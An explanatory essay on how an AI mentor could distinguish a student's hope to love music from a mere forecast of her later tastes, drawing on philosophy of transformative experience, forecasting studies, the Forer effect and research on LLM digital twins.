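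Even if stated goals perfectly predicted how people later changed, that wouldn't settle what their goals were. Brad may correctly predict that he'll get an A without hoping for one. If Jane hopes to love music but never does, her answer in the second week will still have been true.

### Why the mentor may be unable to tell her

A mentor that has watched many students might understand Jane's answers better than she does. It might notice that she brightens whenever she describes the cello line and becomes subdued whenever she mentions her mother, and conclude that she wants the music for herself. Telling her so would seem natural.

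Doyle (2020), in *Aiding self-knowledge*, argues that people have to reach some kinds of self-knowledge for themselves, even though they sometimes turn to an expert partly because the expert is likely to know something about their minds. Doyle asks what the expert's knowledge could be like if the expert can't pass it on just by telling them.

He answers that the expert's knowledge is sometimes proleptic. He uses Callard's word in a slightly different sense, to mean knowledge about attitudes a person would hold if she reflected in certain ways. Self-knowledge can't be proleptic, so the expert can't pass on this knowledge by testimony.

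In Jane's case, the mentor knows that if she thought about the music properly, she would find that she wants it for herself. If the mentor tells her, "You want this for yourself," and she takes its word for it, she learns what she would want if she had done that thinking. But she hasn't done it yet, so she doesn't yet have the attitude and can't know that she has it. By contrast, if a doctor tells her that she is short of iron, she can learn this by trusting the doctor, because it is already true of her.

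People often learn about themselves from other people's remarks, and Doyle's argument allows for this. When a friend rightly says, "You're not angry with him, you're jealous," the remark usually helps because it makes us look again and recognise the jealousy. The argument also applies only in some circumstances. If Jane already wants the music for herself and just hasn't noticed, the mentor may be able to point it out, as the friend did.

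But the mentor may not know which situation it is in. If it records "Jane wants the music for herself" in its user model when it has only learned what she would conclude after thinking about her mother, it will start acting on a decision she hasn't made. It should record that conclusion as conditional and ask her questions that help her think, such as what she would listen to if her mother had been a dentist.

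### An interview for Jane

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers a model for this kind of conversation. Its author drafted the advice he hoped AI systems would give in several situations and compared it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one situation, a product manager at the bank Monzo feels the "itch" to do something else and asks for options. The author thought the answers were acceptable but wanted the systems to explore the itch more.

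In his preferred reply, the assistant describes a few options and then asks why the manager feels restless, suggesting boredom, money, a lack of meaning or a general sense that it is time for a change. When the manager says he wants more meaningful work, the assistant asks what he pictures: helping people he cares about, contributing to something important, having more ownership, or building something from scratch. Each answer would lead to different advice.

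Offering possibilities like this helps people who can't find the words, but it also makes it easy to choose the most flattering one, so Jane's interview should begin with a question that doesn't mention music. The author spent only a couple of days on the note and calls his conclusions very tentative, but he gives a sensible limit on such questioning. The assistant should ask itself whether the user would thank it, now or in hindsight, for widening the conversation, and Brad probably wouldn't because he has an exam on Friday.

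Other researchers are trying to train language models to infer preferences that people don't state. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit preferences, such as not liking spicy food, from deep implicit ones, which lie in someone's wider values and unstated goals. Their example is a person who isn't comfortable sharing her location in real time but wants to keep her family informed. An assistant might suggest an app that sends them her location whenever she arrives somewhere. This would be consistent with what she said, but it would also create a log of her movements, and her deeper concern may be controlling what others know about her life.

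They built a set of 3,000 such preferences and requests, using a simulated council of experts to reason about each case and a language model to criticise every step of the reasoning. Training on this material raised a fairly small model's score from 23.0% to 84.7% on one of their main accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from the data, since ordinary fine-tuning on it reached 83.3%.

In a separate test, people rated how well several models' replies fitted the user over ten turns of conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The new model started at 2.0, reached 4.0 by the third turn and peaked at 4.6 in the seventh. A model that was only prompted to reason step by step also rose from 2.0 to 4.0 within four turns. A few exchanges therefore seem to improve the fit a lot, however the model was trained.

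Jane's case differs because the builders of the data set wrote each user's preference in advance, so there was a definite preference to find. An assistant can also read too much into a remark. The woman who won't share her location may simply be planning a surprise party and have no general views about autonomy. Li and colleagues' method would be most useful to a mentor as a source of guesses to ask Jane about.

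The mentor could use Branwen's trick to choose its questions. Before asking each one, it would write out what a student like Brad and a student like Jane might say, and drop the question if the answers looked the same. Such an interview might go as follows.

| Question | Why the mentor asks it | What Jane might say | What Brad might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you like to be different by the end of the year? | To see whether music comes up before anyone mentions it | "I'd like to get what other people get out of concerts" | "I'd like a better average" |
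| Is there a moment in any piece that you'd like to hear more in? | To look for curiosity | "The bit where the cello comes back, I don't know why" | "Whichever one is on the exam" |
| How would you feel if you dropped music tonight and nobody minded? | To separate a hope from a duty | "A bit sad, as if I'd left early" | "Fine, once I had the credits" |
| What usually stops you listening, and what could you do about it this week? | To separate a hope from a pleasant fantasy | "I drift off in slow movements, so maybe just one, on a walk" | "Nothing, I do the set minutes" |
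| We have one hour. Should we spend it on exam questions or the slow movement? | To make a merely polite answer cost something | "The slow movement, if the essay can wait" | "Exam questions" |
| I think you may want this for yourself, but you might want it for your mother. What have I got wrong? | To let her correct the user model | "It was for her at first. I'm not sure now" | "Neither, I needed a humanities course" |

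Real cases will be less clear-cut. Jane might choose the exam questions because she is behind, and Brad might have a favourite cello passage. In the last question, the mentor offers two explanations and admits that both could be wrong, because a tired student would find it hard to resist a single confident guess. "I'm not sure now" is a good answer, and the mentor should record it without pressing the student to decide.

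The mentor can then combine Jane's answers with what she has done. Her refusal of the notes had raised the probability that she is an aspirant to 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Suppose 80% of aspirants and 40% of grade-seekers say in the interview that they want to love music. An aspirant is twice as likely to say it, so if Jane does, the odds double to 6 to 1 and the probability rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. If she doesn't, the mentor multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.6, and the probability falls to 0.5. Without the refusal, saying she wants to love music would have raised the probability only from 0.3 to about 0.46.

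Doubling the odds is correct only if, among students of the same kind, those who refuse the notes are just as likely as the rest to say they want to love music. This could easily be false. Of the 28 students who refused, 7 were grade-seekers, and they may have refused because they like to look serious. They might then say they want to love music as often as the aspirants do, and Jane's answer would leave the probability at 0.75.

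The order of the question and the test also matters. A student who has just turned down the notes may say she wants to love music in order to explain her choice, and if she is asked first, she may turn down the notes to be consistent with her answer. The mentor could leave a few weeks between the two and vary the order from student to student. If the students who get the question first refuse the notes more often than the others, the question is probably influencing their choice.

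## Why a forecast of the later self is not the hope

After the offer of notes and the interview, the mentor can be fairly confident that Jane hopes to love music. A developer might ask whether the mentor needed to find this out, since it could instead predict what Jane will value in five years and help her towards that. If the forecast showed a later Jane who loves quartets and approves of how she came to love them, it isn't obvious what else the mentor would need to know.

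### Valuing a life before living it

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire. These vampires are immortal, fast and strong, and they drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. The reader's friends and relatives have all become vampires already, and they say it is the best thing ever.

Paul argues that you can't make this choice in the usual way, by working out which option would be better for you. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

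1. To choose by expected value, you need a probability and a value for every outcome, like the odds of a table and the worth of each meal in Nate's choice of restaurant.
2. The value of a new life to you depends largely on what it would be like to live it.
3. You can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one.
4. You therefore can't find the value by imagining yourself as a vampire, and the calculation in step 1 lacks a number.
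5. Becoming a vampire would also change what you care about. Even if somebody gave you the missing number, you would have to decide whether to judge by your present values or the vampire's.

Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches you something you couldn't have known beforehand and changes what you care about. Her main real-life case is having a first child. Someone who never cared much about sleep may care about it a great deal once a baby needs feeding every few hours, and the child may now matter to them more than anything else.

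Some critics deny that the new life is so unknowable. Elizabeth Harman points out that a person who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that if the experience was similar enough, that person has already been through the transformation. Amy Kind thinks we can imagine parenthood by building on experiences like babysitting, and that some people do this better than others. Nomy Arpaly attributes the difficulty to details that never occur to us. Few people have considered, for example, that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach.

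These replies work less well for someone who has never had a particular sense, such as sight. Jane is somewhere in between. If she has grown to love difficult novels, she knows something about acquiring a taste slowly, but not what she will hear in a quartet.

Paul answers that you can choose a transformative experience for the sake of discovery. You ask whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become. You can answer from your present preferences, so the choice is your own and can be rational.

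The answer has an awkward consequence for parents, since curiosity seems a poor reason to have a child. It also doesn't help much with a choice between two discoveries. If Jane has time for either string quartets or Portuguese poetry, a wish to discover doesn't favour one over the other, since both would show her something new. Callard makes this objection, and thinks that an aspirant is guided by a partial grasp of one particular value. A mentor that recorded only Jane's wish for discovery would have no reason to choose a quartet over a poem.

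### Asking people who already live that way

Other people may be able to supply the missing number. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) argues that we can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. In its example, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, and that is reason enough to look. Jane could likewise ask people who love quartets whether coming to love them was worth the trouble.

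Some experimental evidence supports relying on strangers. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments, in one of which female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, 33 women took part, and the abstract says the researchers analysed predictions from 25. Before the date, a woman saw either the man's photograph and profile or another woman's rating of her own date with him. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that seeing the stranger's rating roughly halved the error in the predictions.

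The second experiment found the same advantage among 88 students predicting how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. Yet both the participants and independent judges thought that information about the event would lead to better predictions than another person's reaction.

Gilbert told Lambert in *Pleasure by Proxy* that another person's experience has to be recent to be a useful guide, because people are very bad at remembering how happy they were. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, also found that other people's reports improved forecasts, but the reports had less influence when people also had information about the event. Jane knows a fair amount about her music class, so she might give too little weight to what last year's students tell her.

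Gilbert and colleagues could check each woman's prediction about a speed date against her own reaction a few minutes later, and five minutes with a student is unlikely to have changed what she valued in a date. The vampires' reports in Paul's example, however, come from people whose tastes have changed. Their reports are good evidence that you would enjoy being a vampire once you were one, but you could accept this and still not want to become someone who enjoys it.

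Jane would also need to know that she resembles the people she asks. The philosopher Sarah Moss illustrates this with childbirth. Suppose that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that her own chance of finding it miraculous is 50%. Half of last year's music students may now love quartets, but the share could be much lower among those who needed chocolate to get through a symphony.

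Paul objects that if you adopt the value other people put on an experience, you aren't choosing based on what it would be like for you. This seems too strict for many decisions, since hardly anyone would call it inauthentic to take a friend's advice about a holiday. The objection is stronger when the question is who to become. A mentor could collect thousands of excellent reports from music lovers without learning whether Jane wants to be one.

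### Giving the later self a vote

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that his current values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes treating himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. He would give each self a weight, combine their values into one score for each outcome, and choose the option with the best expected score.

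Forecasting the later self means treating uncertainty about future values like any other uncertainty. If 95% of new parents wished they were childless again, a prospective parent would put a 95% chance on coming to wish the same.

Suppose Jane can spend her evenings on quartets or podcasts. If she chooses quartets, there is a 50% chance that she will come to love them. The 50% is invented, and the example leaves out her past selves.

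| Outcome | Value to present Jane | Value to later Jane | Score with equal weights | Score if later Jane gets 3/4 of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartets, and she comes to love them | 4 | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Quartets, and her tastes stay the same | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Podcasts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, quartets score 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5 on average, and she should stick to podcasts. With three quarters of the weight on later Jane, they score 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.25, and she should listen to the quartets. So the advice depends on how much weight to give a self who doesn't exist yet.

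The method also depends on whether a 10 from one self means the same as a 10 from another. Paul doubts that we can always compare selves this way, though Pettigrew has proposed a way to put their values on a common scale. Paul also objects that the method treats Jane's future self like a third party, one voter among several, when Jane is trying to decide who she herself will be.

Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian shows how far present and future selves can disagree. The Russian is a socialist who will inherit a fortune in land, and he fears that this will make him give up his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He may well predict correctly that his later self will be comfortable and pleased with himself, but he would give that man's wishes no weight.

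A more basic difficulty for a mentor is that the table leaves out Jane's hope. It contains only her present tastes and her possible later ones, and Brad's numbers could be exactly the same. With enough weight on his later self, the method would favour taking up quartets for Brad too, though he has no wish to. Pettigrew could count a hope among a person's present values, but then the mentor would have to find out about the hope before filling in the table.

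### How well people forecast their own change

All of these methods need a forecast of what the later Jane will value, and Jane is an obvious person to ask. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages expect to change much less than they will. They ran six studies with more than 19,000 people, most recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. About 80% of the participants in the larger studies were women.

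In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality test. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. They compared the change that people of one age predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered, for example the predictions of 18-year-olds with the memories of 28-year-olds. The predicted changes were smaller, and the gap was about the same size at every age.

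The same pattern appeared for values such as success and security, among 2,717 people, and for favourites such as music, food and best friends, among 7,130. In the last study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. One group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while the other would pay an average of $80 for a concert next week by their favourite band from ten years ago.

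The researchers didn't follow the same people for ten years, so they couldn't directly check whether anyone's prediction was wrong. They tried to make up for this with an American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. On a measure of agreement where a higher number means less change, the survey's two tests scored 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, current and remembered personality scored 0.51, while current and predicted personality scored 0.65. So people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. But Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the survey used a different personality test.

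He also finds the concert comparison unfair. People know what their old favourite band has done since and may have seen it several times, but they can still hope that their current favourite will make better records.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a statistical objection that may be more damaging. Suppose Jane is equally likely to become 2 points more outgoing or 2 points less. Her best single prediction is no change, yet she is certain to change by 2 points. Quoidbach and colleagues compared only the size of changes, not their direction, so a large group of sensible people like Jane would appear to suffer from the illusion. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a statistics blog post, describes Ellenberg's criticisms as valid.

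Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person, or would change, without mentioning a direction. People still expected less change than they remembered. This is a reasonable reply, though it relies on people's memory of the past.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, tested 155 American college students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. The students predicted smaller changes than they later reported, but more improvement than they achieved.

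On one personality measure, students whose scores fell over the year had predicted an average rise of 3.62 points but dropped by 12.25. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 7.73 points and gained 13.07. Grouping students by outcome exaggerates this contrast, because anyone who predicted a small rise and then fell will look badly mistaken. But the students as a whole also expected more improvement, on average, than they achieved. They seem mainly to have overlooked the possibility of getting worse.

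Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, report a similar complication over a longer period. They compared 2,390 adults' predictions of how satisfied they would be with their lives in ten years with their answers nine years later. In absolute terms, 36% had expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. On average, satisfaction still changed by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, more than the 0.82 predicted. So Quoidbach and colleagues could still say that the illusion was there on average, even though it didn't describe most individuals. Life satisfaction isn't a value, either, so neither result shows how well Jane could predict what she will care about.

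### What machines can forecast

If people forecast themselves poorly, a machine might do better. Several research groups have built digital twins, which are language models given information about one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. So far, the groups have mostly tested each twin against the person as they were when they supplied the information.

Park, Zou and colleagues made over 1,000 of these simulations for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each participant for two hours, and a language model used the transcript to answer survey questions on that person's behalf. The participants retook the surveys at least two weeks later, which showed how consistently they answered. If Jane repeated her own answers 80% of the time and her simulation matched them 68% of the time,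 its normalised accuracy would be 0.68/0.80 = 0.85.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that simulations based on the interviews scored 0.83 on a major American social survey, while simulations given only demographic facts such as age still scored 0.74. The study used the two-week gap to measure consistency, so it doesn't show whether a simulation could foresee a change in a person's values.

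Larger tests have made the scores look less impressive. The Twin-2K-500 data set contains 2,058 Americans' answers to several hundred questions, and digital twins built from it reached a normalised accuracy of about 0.88. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large collection of studies, found that twins did only slightly better than generic AI personas.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) helps explain how a twin can score well and still capture little about the individual. If most students score between 3 and 4 out of 5 for openness, a model that guesses 3.5 for everybody will usually be close, but it will give Jane and Brad the same score. The models in this study often made predictions close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4, now an old model, was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

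A few projects do compare predictions with the person's later self. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) uses a survey of the same Americans, conducted six times between 1986 and 2019. A model is given someone's earlier answers and predicts their 2019 answers, which came eight years after the previous round. The paper calls this kind of forecasting unsolved and describes language models as weak at handling sequences over time. A model could often be right by repeating someone's last answer, so its predictions for people who changed their minds are more informative than its overall score.

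*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) focuses on such changes. It describes LifeMem, a system that uses a record of someone's life events as well as a fixed profile, and tests it on real changes of opinion over fifteen rounds of a British household survey. One comparison replaces the person's own events with random ones to check whether the details of that person's life matter. The same comparison would be useful for a mentor, because a forecast of Jane's tastes that was just as good with a stranger's diary would not be about Jane in particular.

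*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gives invented characters a life event, such as retirement, and measures their personalities before and after. In every model tested, retirement changed the characters in the opposite direction to the change found in studies of real retirees. This is a reason to distrust a model's unaided guess about how an event would change someone, though a model given data on real retirees might do better.

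Other systems let people talk to a simulated older version of themselves. *Future You* (2024), a project from MIT, tailors this character to the user's goals and qualities. Talking with it reduced anxiety and increased future self-continuity, which is how connected people feel to their future selves. *Future You* (2025), a follow-up, found that personalised text, voice and avatar versions all increased future self-continuity compared with a control condition.

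These are effects on people's present feelings, and neither study compared the character with the person the user eventually became. The character could hardly serve as a forecast, because it is based on what the user says she wants. If Jane tells the system that she wants to love quartets, it will show her an older woman who loves them.

### Predicting and resolving

Even an excellent forecast of what people will do can differ from what they hope for. Jane takes up the cello to get closer to the music she wants to love. Suppose one learner in ten still plays after two years. With no other relevant information, the mentor should put her chance of still playing at 10%, but it should not record that she hopes to give up. If she broke her wrist, her chance would fall, but her hope could stay the same. And if Brad's parents paid him to play for two years, the mentor could be nearly certain that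 he would still be playing, even if he didn't hope to be.

On most measures in the study by Molouki and colleagues, about half of the students got worse overall. A perfect forecast made at the start would have predicted this, but it would be absurd to conclude that half of the students had hoped to get worse.

Even the outcome may reveal little about the hope. Suppose that 30% of the learners are aspirants, as in Jane's class, and that 24% of aspirants and 4% of the others still play after two years. Then one learner in ten still plays (0.3 × 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.10). If Jane is still playing, the probability that she was an aspirant rises from 0.3 to 0.72. If she has stopped, it falls only to about 0.25, because most aspirants stop too. A forecast that the mentor makes today from its existing records adds no evidence, because it contains no information beyond those records.

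A mentor also influences which later self comes about. Perhaps Jane would come to love quartets if the mentor suggested a monthly concert, or Portuguese poetry if it suggested a reading group, and would be content either way. Both forecasts could be accurate, and both later Janes might approve of the help they had received, but the mentor would still need to know which of them Jane is trying to become.

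Jane may know the one-in-ten figure herself. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), the philosopher Berislav Marušić asks what people should believe when they resolve to do something that they probably won't do, such as giving up smoking. They seem to ignore the evidence if they believe they'll do it, but they hardly seem to mean it if they don't. He answers that when an action is up to us, we should settle whether we'll do it by deciding, based on our reasons, rather than by predicting it as an observer would. Jane can therefore decide to practise for two years, and believe that she will, without claiming that the figure is wrong.

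One objection is that this excuses wishful thinking. A smoker who has broken nine resolutions could say that the tenth is up to him, and his family would still have good reason to doubt he'll quit. Jane also seems able to resolve to practise every day while admitting that she'll probably stop. And Marušić's answer covers, at most, what is up to her, which includes picking up the cello on Thursday but not coming to love it. The mentor isn't making the decision, so its estimate should stay at 10% until it learns more about her.

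In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah K. Paul (a different philosopher from L. A. Paul) stay closer to the evidence. They observe that people often abandon difficult projects because setbacks make them less confident that further effort will succeed. The setbacks are real evidence, so perseverance can look irrational. They reply that evidence is rarely enough to determine exactly when someone should change her mind. A person with grit can reasonably require more bad news than a neutral observer would before concluding that she will fail. After three terrible lessons, a neutral observer might conclude that Jane will fail, while Jane waits to see how the first term goes.

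One worry is that Jane would be demanding more evidence for the conclusion she dislikes, which is how people usually deceive themselves. Morton and Paul can reply that she must give up when the evidence becomes strong enough, but someone who badly wants to succeed may keep raising that threshold. Morton and Paul also accept that grit can be irrational for people with very little money or opportunity, because finding out late that they were failing could do them serious harm. If Jane is paying for her cello lessons with her rent money, she has good reason to take three terrible lessons seriously.

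## Choosing a check that could show the model to be wrong

The mentor's user model now contains an entry that reads roughly "Jane hopes to love classical music". Several kinds of evidence support it, but it could still be wrong, and the mentor will base months of help on it. To find a mistake, the mentor needs a check that a wrong entry would probably fail. The easiest checks often don't meet this condition.

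| Check | What the mentor measures | When the result arrives | Error it would catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether Jane does what the model predicted | The same day | Mistakes about her habits | A hope that doesn't affect what she does that day |
| Immediate approval | Her rating of a session | Within minutes | Confusing or irrelevant help | Help that she likes but that holds her back |
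| Agreement with her own statement | Whether she accepts the model's description of her | Within minutes | A description she plainly rejects | A description that would fit almost anyone |
| Arranged choice | What she picks when two models predict different choices | When she chooses | A hope that the model has left out or made up | A confusion between hopes that lead to the same choice |
| Ratings by people who know her | Whether friends and family notice a change | After months | A change that exists only in her own reports | Whether she hoped for the change |
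| Progress towards the stated goal | Her movement on a measure chosen at the start | After months | Help that doesn't work | A goal that was wrong from the start |

### Predicting the next action

Suppose a developer builds two user models of Jane. One records that she hopes to love music but usually gives in to podcasts. The other records only that she likes podcasts. Both predict a podcast for each of the next 100 evenings. Jane plays podcasts on 90 evenings and the quartet on the other 10, so both models score a good 90%, which gives the developer no reason to prefer either. Asking for probabilities wouldn't help if both models put the chance of a podcast at 90% every evening.

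Choosing the most accurate model could even make things worse. Imagine a third model that contains no record of Jane's hopes but predicts that she will play the quartet on rainy Sundays, as she tends to do, and so gets 93 evenings right. A mentor that used this model would always suggest the quartet on rainy Sundays and podcasts on all other evenings.

The psychologist Bertram Forer argued in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) that a correct prediction doesn't prove the premises behind it, because people can derive the same prediction from contradictory premises. He cited a study in which judges read case histories and made identical predictions for different reasons. He thought psychologists should trust a method only after confirming a variety of predictions that tell a number of clients apart.

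Predicting actions can therefore help tell the models apart if they sometimes disagree. Suppose the model with the hope had predicted that Jane would play the quartet on two evenings just after her marks came out, and she did. That model would now have 92 evenings right and the podcast model 90. A developer who looked only at the totals might dismiss the two-evening gap, but those evenings contain all the evidence that separates the models. The developer should therefore score the evenings of disagreement separately. If the models never disagree, the mentor will have to arrange situations in which their predictions differ.

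### Approval after a session

The mentor can quickly learn from a thumbs-down that it misread a request, or that it gave Jane the time of Tuesday's concert when she asked about Thursday's. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because either student might approve of a clear summary of the symphony, including a Jane who would have been better off listening to it.

The wording of the question matters too. In the news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the articles that people enjoyed more were not the ones that left them feeling better off. If the mentor can ask only one quick question, "Was that hour well spent?" is probably better than "Did you like it?" But Jane would still answer without being able to hear what she had missed.

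### Why "yes, that is me" is weak evidence

The mentor could show Jane its description of her and ask whether it is right. Forer tested whether people's agreement with such a description shows that it is accurate. He told his introductory psychology class about a questionnaire he had devised on topics such as hobbies, reading and the secret hopes of one's ideal person. The students asked to take it, and 39 did. A week later, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it.

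All 39 sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. One was, "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The students rated the sketch from 0 to 5 for how well it revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, and 34 of them gave it a 4 or a 5. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly's review of research on this effect, gives the average rating as 4.3. On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

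They rated the questionnaire even higher, and only one student gave it less than a 4. The most critical student accepted just five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

The students reasonably agreed that they were self-critical, since nearly everyone is at times, but they were wrong to take their agreement as evidence that the questionnaire worked. 38 of the 39 students accepted the statement about self-criticism, so its likelihood ratio between any two kinds of student must be close to 1. "You want to get more out of music than you do now" might be just as uninformative in a music class.

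The statement that students accepted least often was about hopes: "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic." Twelve students marked it as true, 9 marked it as false and 18 weren't sure. It may have been too unflattering, or students may find it hard to judge whether their hopes are realistic. Either way, a mentor would learn more from claims that Jane could easily reject. The mentor could also include a claim it believes to be false, such as "You would drop music if your friends stopped going to concerts." If she accepts that one too, her agreement with the other claims is weaker evidence that they are true.

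Forer thought that overall verdicts on a sketch were more misleading than verdicts on single statements. Three weeks after revealing the trick, he asked the 32 students present to write down their original ratings from memory. Half of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5 remembered giving it a lower rating. He thought they were protecting their self-esteem. So the mentor should record Jane's verdict in September, rather than ask her in June whether the description had seemed right at the time.

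### Picking one's own description from three

A better test would make people choose. The system writes a short description of who each of 20 people hopes to become. Each person then sees three descriptions in random order: their own and two that the system wrote for similar people. Jane's might be these:

- You want to hear what other people hear in slow movements, and it bothers you that you can't yet.
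- You want to finish the year with marks that keep your options open, and you want to be fair to every course.
- You want to be able to join in when your friends come home talking about a concert.

All three might describe students with the same attendance, marks and listening minutes. Someone who guesses has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one, so 20 guessers would get between 6 and 7 right on average. The probability of 12 or more correct guesses is

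Σ C(20,k) (1/3)ᵏ (2/3)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 12 to k = 20,

which is about 0.013. Twelve or more correct picks would therefore happen by luck about 1.3% of the time, provided that one person's pick doesn't affect another's.

Vague flattery doesn't raise the score in this test. Suppose three classmates each choose from the same three descriptions, and one is so appealing that they all pick it. Only the person it was written for is right, so the score is one in three, the same as guessing would give on average. In Forer's class, all three would have rated that description as accurate.

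The test can also fail a good system. If people recognised their own descriptions 60% of the time, a group of 20 would have only about a 60% chance of making at least 12 correct picks. A larger group would reduce the effect of chance.

Superficial clues also mustn't reveal which description is Jane's. If she told the mentor that she likes the part where the cello comes back, and her description mentions a cello, she may recognise her own remark. The developers would have to remove such details, keep the descriptions about equally long, and choose the other two from those written for people similar to Jane, so that she couldn't easily rule them out.

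Even a clear pass would be stronger evidence about the system than about Jane. With 12 correct picks, 8 people chose somebody else's description, and Jane may have picked her own by luck. If people pick their own description 60% of the time when it is correct and a third of the time when it is incorrect, Jane's picking hers multiplies the odds that it is correct by only 1.8.

People may also recognise their self-image in a description instead of their hope. Thomason's yoga student, who tells herself in class that she feels relaxed, might choose the description of someone who longs to love yoga because she likes to see herself that way. Jane could make the opposite mistake and pick the description about her friends, because a very good description of what she will one day love about quartets might mean little to her now.

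### Writing the prediction down first

An arranged choice, such as the offer of notes, makes Jane give something up instead of just describing herself. But it works as a check only if some response would count against the model. If Jane takes the notes, the mentor could always attribute that to a busy week. The mentor should record in advance what each model predicts and which result would make it change the entry.

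Suppose the mentor plans three such offers in different months. As in the earlier example, an aspirant would accept each one with probability 0.3 and a grade-seeker with probability 0.9, so each acceptance divides the odds that Jane is an aspirant by 3. If the odds start at 3 to 1 and she accepts all three, they fall to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The mentor should then remove the entry, even if it has a good excuse for each acceptance.

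But a part-time job could leave Jane short of time all year, so the mentor should also decide beforehand what would count as a good excuse.

### Ratings by friends and family

People who know Jane can report changes she has missed and dispute changes she has only imagined. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) shows how researchers can collect such reports. In this trial of a coaching app called PEACH, the researchers randomly assigned 1,523 people to start three months of coaching immediately or after a one-month wait.

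Participants first chose one of nine goals, each to increase or decrease one of the five main personality traits. Nobody could choose to become less emotionally stable. Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) report in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* that 26.7% wanted less negative emotion, 26.1% wanted to be more conscientious and 24.6% wanted to be more extraverted. A chatbot contacted participants twice a day with information, tasks, feedback and encouragement.

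People who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted less reported a decrease of 0.58. The researchers also asked each participant to recruit at least three friends, relatives or partners as observers. The observers saw an increase of 0.35 in the first group and a decrease of 0.22 in the second, but the decrease wasn't statistically significant. The self-reported and observed changes remained three months after the coaching ended.

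This is better evidence than self-reports alone, because a participant's wish to feel that the effort had paid off is less likely to explain the friends' ratings. But the friends may have known about the coaching and expected to see results. The random comparison also covers only the first month, after which the waiting group started the programme too.

Dropout is a bigger problem. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 36.2% of the people who filled in the first questionnaire also filled in the one at the end of the coaching. Those who stayed were somewhat more conscientious at the start, by 0.15 standard deviations in their own ratings and 0.29 in other people's. Nobody knows how much those who dropped out changed. As a rough illustration, if 36.2% of people increased by 0.52 and the rest did not change, the average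 increase would be only about 0.19. A mentor that judged itself by the students still talking to it in June would likewise not know how much the others had changed.

Olaru and colleagues also found that participants and observers could disagree about which narrower parts of a trait had changed. People who had wanted to become more extraverted reported that their sociability rose by 0.89 standard deviations during the coaching, but their observers reported no significant change. Three months later, the observers reported that these people's assertiveness had risen by 0.40 standard deviations, while the participants reported no significant change. The observer figures come from fewer than 80 participants, so the exact pattern may not replicate.

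The choice of observers might also explain the disagreement. Most were very close to the participants, and their average closeness was 6.24 on a scale from 1 to 7. Olaru and colleagues suggest that someone who has known a person for years may dismiss a few months of different behaviour as a passing phase. Friends may also never see the relevant behaviour, such as how someone talks to strangers. The researchers recommend choosing observers who met the person recently and see them often, or who know them in a relevant setting. For Jane, the classmate who sits next to her during the listening sessions might be a better observer than her mother.

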